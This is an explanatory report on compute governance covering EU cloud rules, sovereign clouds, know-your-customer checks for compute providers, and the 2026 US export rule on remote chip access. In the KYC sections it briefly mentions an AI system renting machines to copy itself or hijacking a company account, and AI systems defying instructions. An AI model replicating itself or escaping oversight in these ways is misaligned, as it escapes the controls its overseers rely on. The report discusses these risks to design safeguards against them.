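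Amazon's point about gateways is serious, because the DMA's tests suit app stores and search engines better than rented servers. Its evidence of competition is weaker. It cites a Deloitte figure that more than 70% of European customers use several cloud providers, but doesn't say who commissioned the research. A company that has its email with Microsoft and its website with Amazon would count towards that figure, even if it could not move either to another provider.

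*Brussels vs. Brussels*, which the Washington think tank CSIS published before the final decision, objects instead that Amazon and Microsoft will answer to two sets of officials about overlapping duties. National authorities enforce the Data Act, while the Commission enforces the DMA. CSIS also fears that the designation could strengthen the two companies, because they can afford the lawyers and customers may value a provider whose obligations are clear. It recommends joint guidance on how to comply with both laws.

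### Using one set of evidence in several countries

Providers face the same problem worldwide as they do with two overlapping EU laws, but on a larger scale. Suppose a provider sells the same AI service in five countries, each of which requires 100 security checks, and 80 of the checks are identical everywhere. If every country insists on its own certification, the provider has to pass 500 checks. If the countries accept each other's results for the identical checks, it has to pass only 180, made up of the 80 common checks and 20 local ones in each country.

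Governments can make more of their requirements identical by using common standards. *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) recommends that lawmakers refer to international standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 instead of writing their own rules from scratch. ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organisation should manage its AI, for example by assigning responsibility and assessing risks. Certification to the standard is therefore evidence about a company's procedures, and a regulator would still have to test whether a particular model is safe.

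There are also more than 1,400 standards related to AI, according to datasets that Faveri and colleagues cite. They suggest "crosswalks", documents that match each requirement in one framework with its equivalent in another, so that a provider can see which evidence it can use for both.

Regulators can share a format for evidence even where their rules differ. The EU and California have different compute thresholds and count different operations towards them. A developer could keep one record of the chips, hours and tokens used in each stage of training, and each regulator could apply its own counting rule to it. A single total would be much less useful because nobody could tell what it included. Several governments can test such arrangements together in a *regulatory sandbox*, a supervised trial. Faveri and colleagues mention sandboxes involving Britain, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore.

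Under *mutual recognition*, each government accepts the other's certificates without repeating the checks. This saves the most work but requires the most trust, because a provider could take its system to whichever country had the most lenient certifiers and then sell it in all the others. Governments can reduce that risk by inspecting each other's certifiers and by recognising only an agreed list of checks. They could write the terms into trade agreements, which already contain some digital rules.

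Certificates do not help when laws conflict. If one country requires a provider to hand over its logs and another forbids it to send them abroad, no certificate will allow the provider to comply with both laws.

The economic benefit is uncertain. Faveri and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by APEC, a forum of Pacific governments that promotes trade, that interoperable frameworks could increase cross-border AI services by 11% to 44% a year. The range is wide, so the finding is better evidence that services would increase than of how much. Small companies would probably gain the most relative to their size, since they have fewer staff to handle paperwork for several legal regimes.

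### Sovereign clouds

Some governments would reject foreign evidence, however good, because they care about who controls the provider. They want a *sovereign cloud*. The term has no agreed definition, but *Sovereign Cloud–AI Conundrum* (Whyman, 2025) describes a range of requirements. The mildest are that data stays in the country and that local citizens run the machines. Stricter ones include a local copy of the source code or majority local ownership.

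France has one of the strictest systems. Government agencies, and companies that the state considers critical, must keep their most sensitive data with a provider certified under the SecNumCloud scheme. A certified provider must be at least 61% EU-owned and immune from non-EU law. Google and Microsoft can serve these customers only by licensing their technology to French-owned ventures. An attempt to apply similar conditions across the EU through EUCS, a planned cybersecurity certificate, has so far failed.

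European governments mainly fear that American authorities could use the CLOUD Act to demand data that American providers store in Europe, and that the US government could order those providers to stop serving a European customer. The second fear became more concrete in May 2025, when the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to his Microsoft email account after the US had sanctioned him. In a survey by Bitkom, a German industry association, 78% of respondents thought that Germany depended too much on American cloud providers.

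The providers have responded with promises and new legal structures. Microsoft has promised to fight in court any order to suspend its European operations, and to keep a copy of its source code in Switzerland. Amazon is spending €7.8 billion on a separate European cloud, under a German company led by EU citizens. These measures would help keep services running if the connection to the United States were lost. But the American parents still own their European subsidiaries, so an American order to a parent could conflict with a subsidiary's duties under European law.

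Whyman argues that ownership rules cost far too much for what they achieve, since a sovereign cloud has essentially the same technical security as an ordinary one. He cites an estimate that the ownership conditions proposed for EUCS would, within two years, cost the EU between €29 billion and €610 billion a year (very roughly 0.2% to 3.4% of its annual output), depending on how widely governments applied them. He attributes the estimate to "a European think tank study" without saying there who paid for it. Legislators should check who funded the study before relying on it, because American cloud companies would lose the most business under such rules.

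The width of the range suggests that a rule confined to the most sensitive government work would cost a small fraction of one covering banks, hospitals and energy companies. The proponents of EuroStack, a plan for European-owned technology from chips to applications, have themselves proposed an initial investment of €300 billion. They have an interest in making the plan look affordable, so the final bill could well be higher.

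A government also has to consider what it would lose if a foreign provider cut it off. In 2018 Lloyd's of London, whose members insure against such events, estimated that losing a top cloud provider for three to six days would cost the United States between $6.9 billion and $14.7 billion. Dependence on the cloud has grown since then, and a political dispute could last much longer than six days. The case for sovereign clouds depends heavily on how likely such a dispute is, which nobody can reliably estimate.

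Whyman recommends sorting government work by risk and applying the strict requirements only to the top tier. The same approach is sensible for frontier AI, because Europe has so little of the hardware. CSIS reports that European companies' share of their own cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. If the EU required European ownership for all advanced AI, its businesses would have very few places to run it.

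### Does easier switching weaken oversight?

Compute providers work best as a point of control when there are few of them and customers cannot easily leave. A regulator can inspect five large companies more thoroughly than 50 small ones. A provider's threat to cut off a customer is also less effective if the customer can move to a competitor. When Microsoft cut off some services to Israel's defence ministry, for instance, the military intelligence unit Unit 8200 reportedly planned to move its data to Amazon.

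The EU's Data Act and Digital Markets Act will probably make little difference to frontier developers, the cloud customers that most concern AI regulators. These developers already use several clouds and can copy a checkpoint in hours. They have difficulty moving because few companies have 100,000 connected chips to spare, and neither law creates more chips. The main beneficiaries will be ordinary businesses, such as insurers, which frontier rules mostly don't cover. Many of them will move from one hyperscaler to another, so regulators will have the same number of companies to inspect.

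Making it easier to switch cloud providers could strengthen enforcement in some cases. A regulator will hesitate to shut down a provider's service if hospitals depend on it and cannot switch. That dependence also gives the provider bargaining power over the regulator, in addition to any political influence that comes with its size. If the hospitals could switch within a week, the regulator could act sooner and do less harm.

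Oversight should therefore continue when a customer changes providers. Every provider above a certain size would need the same duties, ideally under a common international baseline, so that a developer would gain nothing by moving to a less careful one. When a large customer left, the old provider could send the regulator the customer's final compute total. A regulator that ordered one provider to refuse a customer would have to notify the others as well.

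Competition law and oversight law can be compatible, and Ramzanali proposes portability and customer checks in the same bill, but the drafters would have to resolve some conflicts. Ramzanali also wants cloud providers to be neutral, and if that meant serving all customers on equal terms, the law would need an exception for customers whom a regulator had told providers to refuse. Record keeping could also conflict with the DMA because, according to Faisal, its limits on what gatekeepers can impose on departing customers extend to data retention periods. A law that requires a provider to keep a developer's usage records should be explicit that this applies after the developer leaves, or the developer could argue that the DMA entitles it to have them deleted.

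## Know-your-customer checks for large-scale compute

A regulator can follow a developer from one provider to the next only if both providers know who the developer is. Billing details aren't enough, because customers supply them. In a *know-your-customer* (KYC) check, the provider has to verify who the customer is and who controls it. Banks have done this for decades to prevent money laundering. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describes two ways to apply the practice to AI. Compute providers could check the developers who rent their machines, and AI companies could check the people who use their models.

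### Checking an invented start-up

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adapts banks' know-your-customer rules into a list of steps for compute providers. Suppose a start-up called Tern asks a reseller for 5,000 H100s for six months to train a model that controls warehouse robots. The reseller rents the machines from a hyperscaler and charges Tern $2 per chip-hour, or about $43 million in total.

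The reseller first verifies Tern's identity by collecting the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors, and comparing them with government registries. Egan and Heim expected this to be easy, since companies already give their banks the same information. They also wanted to guard against the risk, which banks don't have, that an AI system might try to rent machines to run copies of itself. A provider that deals only with verified legal entities would be harder to fool. A system that took over a real company's account would still pass the identity check, so the provider also has to keep monitoring the account.

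Next, the reseller looks for Tern's *beneficial owners*, the people who ultimately own or control it. Egan and Heim use the US Treasury's definition, which covers anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or who directly or indirectly owns at least 25% of it. Tern's two founders hold 45% and 15%, an American venture fund holds 10%, and a foreign holding company holds the other 30%. One investor owns 90% of the holding company, and so indirectly owns 27% of Tern and counts as a beneficial owner. With 80% of the holding company, the investor would indirectly own 24% of Tern and would count only if they had substantial control, such as through a right to appoint Tern's chief executive.

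It can be hard for a cloud provider to confirm who controls a customer. In January 2024, the US Treasury began requiring companies to report who controls them, but it exempted American companies in March 2025. A provider checking an American start-up therefore has to rely largely on the start-up's own documents.

Tern also states that it plans four months of training, then two months of testing. The reseller can judge whether this plan is plausible without seeing any code. An order for 5,000 chips on one fast network is consistent with a training run, and the number of chips limits how much computation Tern can perform. At 40% utilisation, the cluster would perform about 3.1 × 10^25 operations in six months, passing the EU's threshold for presumed systemic risk after 58 days. Even at full 16-bit speed, it could perform only 7.7 × 10^25 operations in six months, which is below the threshold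 of 10^26 in California and New York.

Egan and Heim's examples of answers that call for closer scrutiny include a name on a sanctions list, strong links to a country of concern, money from an unclear source, and a request for far more compute than leading models need. Tern's foreign investor hasn't explained where its money came from, so the reseller asks. Under Egan and Heim's plan, Tern could lose its access if it refused to answer. Tern sends audited accounts showing that the money came from the sale of a shipping business, and the reseller approves the contract.

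The reseller keeps the documents and a note of why it approved the contract, while the hyperscaler keeps the count of chip-hours. Egan and Heim also propose that providers record the customers they turn away, which could help investigators later.

The check continues after Tern gets its machines. After three months, Tern asks for 20,000 chips for another six months. It has already used about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, and with the larger cluster its total would pass 10^26 in about four months. Egan and Heim wanted providers to keep a running total so that they could do the full check before a customer crossed the threshold. The reseller looks at Tern's owners again and asks why a robot model needs so much computing. If the answers are satisfactory, the reseller has nothing suspicious to report. If the foreign investor had since been put on a sanctions list, the reseller would have to report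 this to the government and probably refuse the order.

Resellers make these checks harder. A customer that used several resellers could rent far more compute than any of them knew, and the hyperscaler could work out the total only if every reseller identified its customers in the same way. Resellers have a commercial reason not to identify their customers to the hyperscaler, which could then offer those customers the same machines directly. A rule could let resellers keep the customer documents and give the hyperscaler only a coded number for each customer.

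### From Microsoft's blueprint to a draft US rule

Microsoft promoted the idea early. Smith's 2023 talk *Governing AI* presented the company's five-point blueprint for AI law. Microsoft said its approach came from working with banks, which had to verify customers' identities, assess their risk and monitor their transactions, and it thought a similar approach could work for AI (quoted in Windows Central, *Microsoft outlines its 'AI Customer Commitments' to keep artificial intelligence in check*). It called this "KY3C", for customer, cloud and content. In July, Microsoft (2023) promised to support an expanded KYC scheme and licences for highly capable models. Two months later, Smith (2023) testified to the US Senate that the law should require AI developers to know their customers, the cloud they used and the content their systems produced.

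Smith testified that developers should have this duty, while Egan and Heim proposed giving it to compute providers. They suggested setting the threshold at about the compute used to train GPT-4, then one of the most capable models, so that the scheme would cover only a handful of projects at first. The government would review the threshold regularly. They also suggested that the scheme might cover companies that train models on their own machines.

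The Commerce Department published a draft rule on 29 January 2024. According to a summary by the law firm Blank Rome, it would require American infrastructure-as-a-service providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Providers would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would let the department restrict or ban access by particular foreigners, or by customers in particular countries.

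Under the US Department of Commerce's proposed rule, each cloud provider would have needed a written customer identification programme suited to its own risks (JD Supra, *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*, 2024). The department could have granted exemptions, and existing export controls and sanctions would have continued to apply (Arnold & Porter, *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification*, 2024).

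The identity checks had no compute threshold. The draft's definition of IaaS included free trials, according to Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024). Slack, Duffy and colleagues point out in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that it also included content delivery networks, which store copies of web pages close to their readers, and the services that look up website addresses. A student in Brazil who opened a trial account to host a web page could therefore have faced an identity check, while an American company with only American owners could have rented 100,000 accelerators without one.

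The proposed rule was this broad because it had two aims. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* traces the rule to two executive orders. President Trump issued the first in the last days of his first term, to stop foreign hackers from using American cloud services. The second was President Biden's AI order of October 2023. A rule against hacking has to cover small customers, since a hacker may need only one small server briefly, but a rule about frontier AI doesn't. The department therefore proposed checks on many ordinary customers who had no bearing on frontier AI.

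The rule then stalled. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but left his own earlier order in place. The entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws, still described the rule as a proposal, based on a copy from March 2025. In December 2026, Microsoft was calling for a legal duty to check customers, which suggests that no general duty had taken effect by then.

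### SB 1047's duties for cluster operators

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required know-your-customer checks on both American and foreign customers, but only when a customer used enough compute to train a model that the bill covered.

The cluster's operator would have had to obtain the customer's identity, contact details, source of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It would have had to repeat this before each later use on that scale. It would also have had to log the IP address and time of each access, keep its records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request. It would have needed the ability to promptly shut down all the machines training or running the customer's models.

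The bill defined a computing cluster as a set of linked machines with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second. That is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision or 50,000 at 8-bit, and the bill didn't specify which precision to use. It also set no time limit for deciding whether a customer had "sufficient" compute. At 40% utilisation, Tern's 5,000 chips would take about 19 months to perform 10^26 operations, and operators could reasonably have disagreed about whether this was enough to train a covered model. A time limit of, say, six months would have avoided the problem.

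SB 53, which California enacted a year later, has no such duties for cluster operators.

### Objections about cost and objections about fact

The Commerce Department accepted comments on its draft rule until 29 April 2024. Slack and colleagues, lawyers who were advising technology companies, called the requirements "potentially burdensome". The burden would have been worst for small accounts. If verifying a customer costs a provider $10, that is trivial compared with the $240,000 a day that a customer like Tern pays, but a trial customer pays nothing. The department could have exempted small accounts or decided that the extra security was worth the money.

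The draft also had problems that more money wouldn't solve. A provider would have had to report a transaction if it knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, that the transaction "could result in the training of a large AI model" with the potential to help in cyberattacks. A provider can often tell from its telemetry that a large cluster is training something, but not what the finished model will be able to do, which even the developer learns only by testing it.

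The definition of IaaS also covered services that look up website addresses. Nobody can train a model on these, so including them did nothing for the AI part of the rule, though it may have helped against hackers. The rule also placed duties on foreign resellers, but an American provider may see only the reseller's account, and the privacy law of the reseller's country may limit what the reseller can pass on about its customers.

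To check an objection about compliance costs, a regulator needs the provider's figures and a way to audit them, because those costs are mostly private. Outside experts can check technical and legal objections. For example, an independent engineer can establish whether a particular service can train a model, and a lawyer abroad can say what a reseller may disclose.

### Microsoft's proposal of December 2026

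Microsoft returned to the idea on 8 December 2026, the day the EU designated its cloud as a gatekeeper. The company's policy paper, *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), proposes KYC checks at several points in the AI supply chain. In the accompanying blog post of the same name, Smith (2026) warned that AI systems had defied instructions that year and that AI-enabled cyberattacks had taken down services.

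A customer would face a check if it wanted either "frontier-scale compute" or elevated access to a model's high-risk capabilities. The second might apply to a security company that wants a model with fewer restrictions on hacking. In both cases the provider would have to find out who was getting access, who ultimately controlled it, and whether later activity indicated a hijacked account, evasion or serious misuse. The paper's summary gives no number for "frontier-scale", so it is unclear whether Tern's first order would count.

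The checks would also cover intermediaries, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), so a hyperscaler probably couldn't check only Tern's reseller. Microsoft says it already runs checks in proportion to risk on Foundry, its service for building with AI models. It wants larger providers to share their tools with smaller ones, and NodoZone's *Microsoft propone controles de identidad para la IA en la nube* (2026) reports that Microsoft says it is ready to share its own. A small provider would avoid the cost of building its own tools, but it would depend on a competitor that might learn about its customers.

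Smith also wants the US government to make cloud companies report suspicious behaviour, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026).

| Proposal | Customers checked | What triggers a check | Resellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim, 2023 | All, and possibly developers using their own machines | About as much compute as GPT-4's training | Provider looks into them where relevant |
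| US draft rule, 2024 | Foreign | Opening an account | Foreign resellers check their own customers |
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | All | Enough compute to train a covered model | No separate duty |
| Microsoft, 2026 | All | Frontier-scale compute or elevated access to high-risk capabilities | Included |

Smith presents these checks partly as an answer to open-weight models, which nobody can take back once people have downloaded them. Constantin (2026) explains in *Microsoft says 'AI is slipping beyond our control', seeks a safety law* that Microsoft wants government testing only at the "true frontier" and would exempt open-weight models to spare smaller developers. Cloud providers would then be one of the remaining safeguards.

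This could hinder someone who needs a large cluster to retrain an open model, but it would do much less to hinder someone who only wants to run one. Each of GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox cost about $1,000. At $2 per chip-hour, that would rent an eight-chip machine for less than three days, which is far below frontier scale. Microsoft's second trigger wouldn't help either, because a customer running an open model on bare machines doesn't need anyone to grant elevated access.

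Interconnected, a technology newsletter, had made a related criticism of compute thresholds in 2023, arguing that an American regulator would want to know about a terrorist group or a blacklisted company renting even a few chips. It suggested constantly comparing cloud companies' customer lists with the government's lists of restricted organisations. Software can do this cheaply for every account, although it won't find customers who hide behind another company. It would be sensible to check every customer's name and reserve the full check, which Tern went through, for the few who rent thousands of chips.

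Microsoft also wants governments to agree on a common baseline, so that customers can't seek out the country with the weakest checks. The baseline would include shared triggers for closer scrutiny and minimum standards for verifying customers and beneficial owners, monitoring, record keeping and protected information sharing. Smith hopes for a US law in the first half of 2027, but KBY Technologies cites reports that the Trump administration opposes AI regulation and that a bipartisan bill would probably face a veto.

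### What banks' experience suggests

Know-your-customer checks are expensive for banks. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide on fighting financial crime in 2022. The estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products.

Banks' know-your-customer checks catch little criminal money. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of criminal proceeds moving through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, 19 institutions had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity. At the median institution, investigators followed up on about 4% of the reports. If that share were typical, only about one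 alert in 600 would have led to follow-up. These figures don't count the criminals whom the checks deter, or the cases in which a bank's records help an investigation that began elsewhere. Even so, the results are poor for the tens of billions of dollars spent on the checks.

Know-your-customer checks are easier for compute providers than for banks in several ways. Interconnected noted in 2023 that the United States had more than 4,000 banks but only a handful of cloud providers that mattered for AI. Neoclouds have since added to that number, but it is still small. A large training run occupies the same machines for weeks, whereas money can cross several borders in a day. A provider that rents out 5,000 chips also negotiates with the customer, so its staff have a chance to notice if the customer's explanation seems odd.

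The number of customers makes the biggest difference. If 500 customers worldwide rented enough compute to need a full check, and each check cost $50,000 a year in staff time, the total would be $25 million, less than a thousandth of what American financial institutions spend. If the checks wrongly flagged 5% of these customers, providers would have 25 cases to review by hand. A provider that checked a million small accounts with the same error rate would have 50,000. The customer numbers and the cost per check are guesses, but they show why a scheme limited to large customers could avoid most of the banks' problem with false alarms, while one like the Commerce Department's draft could reproduce it.

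Banks' experience also suggests that a duty needs enforcement from the start. Egan and Heim describe how American regulators failed to enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then led to a sharp increase in reports, but also to more evasive behaviour by customers. Penalties can also make companies report anything faintly unusual, so a compute rule would need to define clearly what providers must report.

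### Privacy, small providers and customers abroad

A full check collects a lot of personal information. Egan and Heim's list includes the home addresses, dates of birth and government identification numbers of a company's owners and key staff. They say the provider doesn't need access to the customer's code or data, which largely addresses the worry about trade secrets, but every extra copy of a passport number increases the risk of theft. A bank or specialist company could instead verify the documents and send the provider only the result, with the originals available to investigators.

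Customers may also worry about how a provider with its own AI lab will use their stated plans. The provider could keep its compliance staff separate from its lab and sales teams, and the law could forbid it to use the information for anything other than the customer checks.

The burden on small providers depends on where the threshold is. A provider with only 5,000 H100s could earn up to $88 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. Three compliance staff at $200,000 each would cost about 0.7% of that. A company with a few dozen servers couldn't afford those staff, but it also couldn't host a frontier training run. Interconnected warns that more rules for cloud companies will strengthen the largest ones and make it harder for newcomers to compete. A high threshold reduces that danger. Shared tools would also help, particularly if a public body or an independent company ran them.

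Customers could avoid one country's checks by renting compute abroad. Frontier developers would struggle to find enough chips elsewhere, but Tern needs only 5,000 and would have more choice. One country's checks would therefore work less well for customers of Tern's size. Egan and Heim considered international cooperation essential in the long run and pointed to a model from banking, the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989. Its members write its 40 recommendations into their own laws. It also publishes a list of countries with weak safeguards, and customers from those countries then face stricter checks elsewhere.

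A common standard doesn't ensure that firms comply. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. International standards required these firms to identify their customers, but in 48% of replies the firm didn't ask for proper identification, and in 22% it didn't ask for any. Firms in tax havens followed the rules better than firms in rich countries. Governments that adopt a baseline for compute could test it the same way, by posing as invented start-ups like Tern and recording which providers and resellers ask about the foreign investor.

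## Export controls on rented compute

The United States has restricted exports of its best AI chips to China since October 2022. For the next four years, a Chinese company that could not buy those chips could still legally rent them in a third country, such as Malaysia or Japan. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued a rule requiring a licence for much of this business. Compute providers around the world now have to find out where their customers' parent companies are based.

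### How the gap arose

Export controls apply to goods, software and technology that cross a border or change hands abroad. When a customer rents a chip, the chip stays where it is and the customer receives only the results of its calculations. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap in the controls to a January 2009 BIS opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export rules. BIS reaffirmed the opinion in 2014.

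In November 2023 BIS began to require a licence for shipping advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement*. A Chinese company then needed a licence to equip its own data centre in Singapore with these chips, but it could still rent the same chips from a Singaporean company.

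The best-known early case is iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company under US trade restrictions. It rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot buy the chips.

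Neither source estimates how many chips are rented. The largest figures in the press are for chip purchases, which are a different problem. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and a Chinese company called Megaspeed, and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. At $40,000 a chip, $12 billion would buy 300,000 chips. That would be a very large diversion if most of them reached China, but it would not measure how much compute Chinese companies rent legally, which providers have in their billing records.

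### Who needs a licence

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November. It is an *interim final rule*, meaning BIS issued it in final form before taking public comments. BIS still controls the chips and has not redefined renting as an export, but whether a licence is needed now depends partly on who will use the chips.

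Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips are for a data centre that will provide a "significant" volume of compute, directly or indirectly, to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group contains more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS reviews applications case by case.

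Under US export regulations, *knowledge* includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, and BIS can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. A server maker therefore can't protect itself by never asking a data centre about its customers. It has to ask the data centre, which has to ask its customers.

The licensing duty continues after the sale. If a provider in Osaka buys 2,000 H100s for Japanese customers and a year later wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, it needs a licence for the change of use. This applies even if the provider bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with an American seller. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't exempt them from the rule. Many other export controls, by contrast, ignore American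 parts that make up only a small share of a foreign product's value.

Providers that already supplied significant compute to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Losing access to new chips would be a serious penalty for a provider that needs them every year or two. Whether a provider meets the deadline also depends on how quickly BIS processes its application. Morrison Foerster describes some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier rental arrangements as "contestable", so providers may challenge this part of the rule.

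BIS made an exception for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose which videos or products to show a user, because it doesn't consider them the same threat to national security. It also allowed a conditional 30-day grace period for shipments already on their way.

### The five added countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS sees an unacceptably high risk that chips will be diverted from these countries, and the Secretary of Commerce can add other countries to the list. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions, but they still need a licence if they rent enough of the chips to Chinese customers.

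The two requirements combine as follows for a provider that buys new H100s:

| Data centre | Provider's parent | H100s rented to a Chinese company | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Japanese | None | No |
| Japan | Japanese | 1,000 | Yes, because of the customer |
| Malaysia | Malaysian | None | Yes, because of the country |
| Malaysia | American | None | No, but the exporter must report |
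| Malaysia | American | 1,000 | Yes, because of the customer |

A Malaysian neocloud with no Chinese customers therefore needs a licence for chips that Amazon could install in Malaysia without one. The difference in treatment makes sense if BIS trusts American companies more or can punish them more easily, but it also gives them an advantage over local competitors.

BIS also wants governments to help with enforcement. If a country tolerates evasion, BIS says it will consider responses such as import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status for the country under US export controls.

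### Twelve million TPP in chips

The rule treats compute as significant if its aggregate *total processing performance* (TPP) is above 12,000,000. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same at either precision. TPP therefore avoids the ambiguity in SB 1047's definition of a computing cluster, which gave a speed but no precision.

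Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* supports the figure of 15,800. It equates 790 million TPP, a national quota in an earlier rule that BIS never enforced, with roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. To find the aggregate, licence applicants add up the TPP of all the chips, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations from August 2026. If the new rule uses the same method, the threshold works out as follows:

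| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 5,000 | 2,400 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 330 |

A threshold of 760 H100s is low for a rule about advanced AI, at less than a hundredth the size of the largest clusters. Renting that many chips at $2 per chip-hour costs about $13 million a year, and they draw about one megawatt. At 40% utilisation, they would take just over a year to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for presumed systemic risk, and more than ten years to reach 10^26, the threshold in California's law.

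BIS says it wants to prevent companies from both training and running advanced models, and 760 H100s are enough to run a large model for many users. It is also harder for a customer to stay below a low threshold by splitting a large job. But the threshold will affect many Chinese companies that have no prospect of training a frontier model.

TPP measures speed, so it doesn't reflect how long a customer keeps the chips. A Chinese company that rented 1,000 H100s for a day would use 24,000 chip-hours and exceed 12,000,000 TPP. One that rented 700 for a year would use about 6 million chip-hours and stay below it. Providers' billing records could support an additional limit on chip-hours, which would measure the work done better than TPP does.

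### Two sites on one network

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

Suppose a Chinese company rents 500 H100s in Tokyo and another 500 in Osaka from the same provider. Each group has a TPP of about 7.9 million, which is below the threshold. The provider needs a licence only if the two sites are linked, because the total of 15.8 million then exceeds the threshold.

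Most large clouds would have trouble showing that their sites are separate, because failover depends on the links between them. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. A provider that did this could keep better track of its total, but those customers might lose the protection of a backup site.

It is less clear what happens when the customer links the sites. A Chinese company could rent 500 chips from each of two unrelated providers and use its own software to divide work between them. The providers might not know about each other. If such sites counted as linked, each provider's duties would depend on a contract it had never seen. If they didn't, the customer could rent thousands of chips in groups of 700.

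Chips scattered in this way would be poorly suited to training one large model but adequate for inference, including generating practice examples for a model the company trains in China.

### What providers have to find out

BIS requires data centres to perform "robust due diligence" that covers whether persons in Macau or the D:5 countries directly or indirectly own or control a customer. Chip sellers have applied a headquarters test to buyers since 2023, but this kind of check will be new to many compute providers.

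Suppose that Tern, the invented start-up, rents its 5,000 H100s from a provider in Japan. The chips have a combined TPP of about 79 million, more than six times the threshold. Tern has its headquarters in the United States and no majority owner, but a foreign holding company owns 30% of it. If that company were in Shanghai, Tern would probably still not have a Chinese parent, but the provider would have to find out about the stake and judge whether it gave the holding company enough control to count as one.

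The provider also has to know which chips each customer uses, at which sites, and whether the number is growing. Its billing and scheduling systems already hold this information for direct customers. The rule also covers indirect access, so the provider needs information about resellers' customers, but a reseller may not want to name them. The provider could require each reseller to report how many chips companies with Chinese parents are using, without naming the companies.

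Several other questions are difficult to settle without guidance from BIS:

- Does a provider count each Chinese customer separately or all of them together? BIS's introduction to the rule refers to "companies" in one place and "an entity" in another. Three unrelated Chinese start-ups with 300 H100s each would be well below the threshold separately but above it together, at 14.2 million TPP.
- How should a provider count a hosted model? A Chinese business that sends requests to a model in Singapore uses a small, changing share of many chips, and never rents any particular one. It may be receiving "indirect access" to computing power, but TPP is a poor way to measure how much.
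- How can a provider tell that a job is a commercial recommender system? Telemetry can help distinguish training from inference, but a recommender system involves both, as does a chatbot. A Chinese social media company could also use the same cluster for recommendations by day and for training a language model at night.

The provider could ask the social media company to sign a statement about its use of the cluster and to run the recommender system on dedicated machines. The provider could then ask further questions if the pattern of power use or network traffic changed. These measures would make it harder for the provider to claim ignorance if the statement turned out to be false, though they wouldn't prove what the customer was doing.

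BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting, possibly through trade associations, on the threshold and on how to add up linked sites. BIS could clarify these points in response, but the rule is already in force, and the 90 days for existing services end less than a month after comments close.

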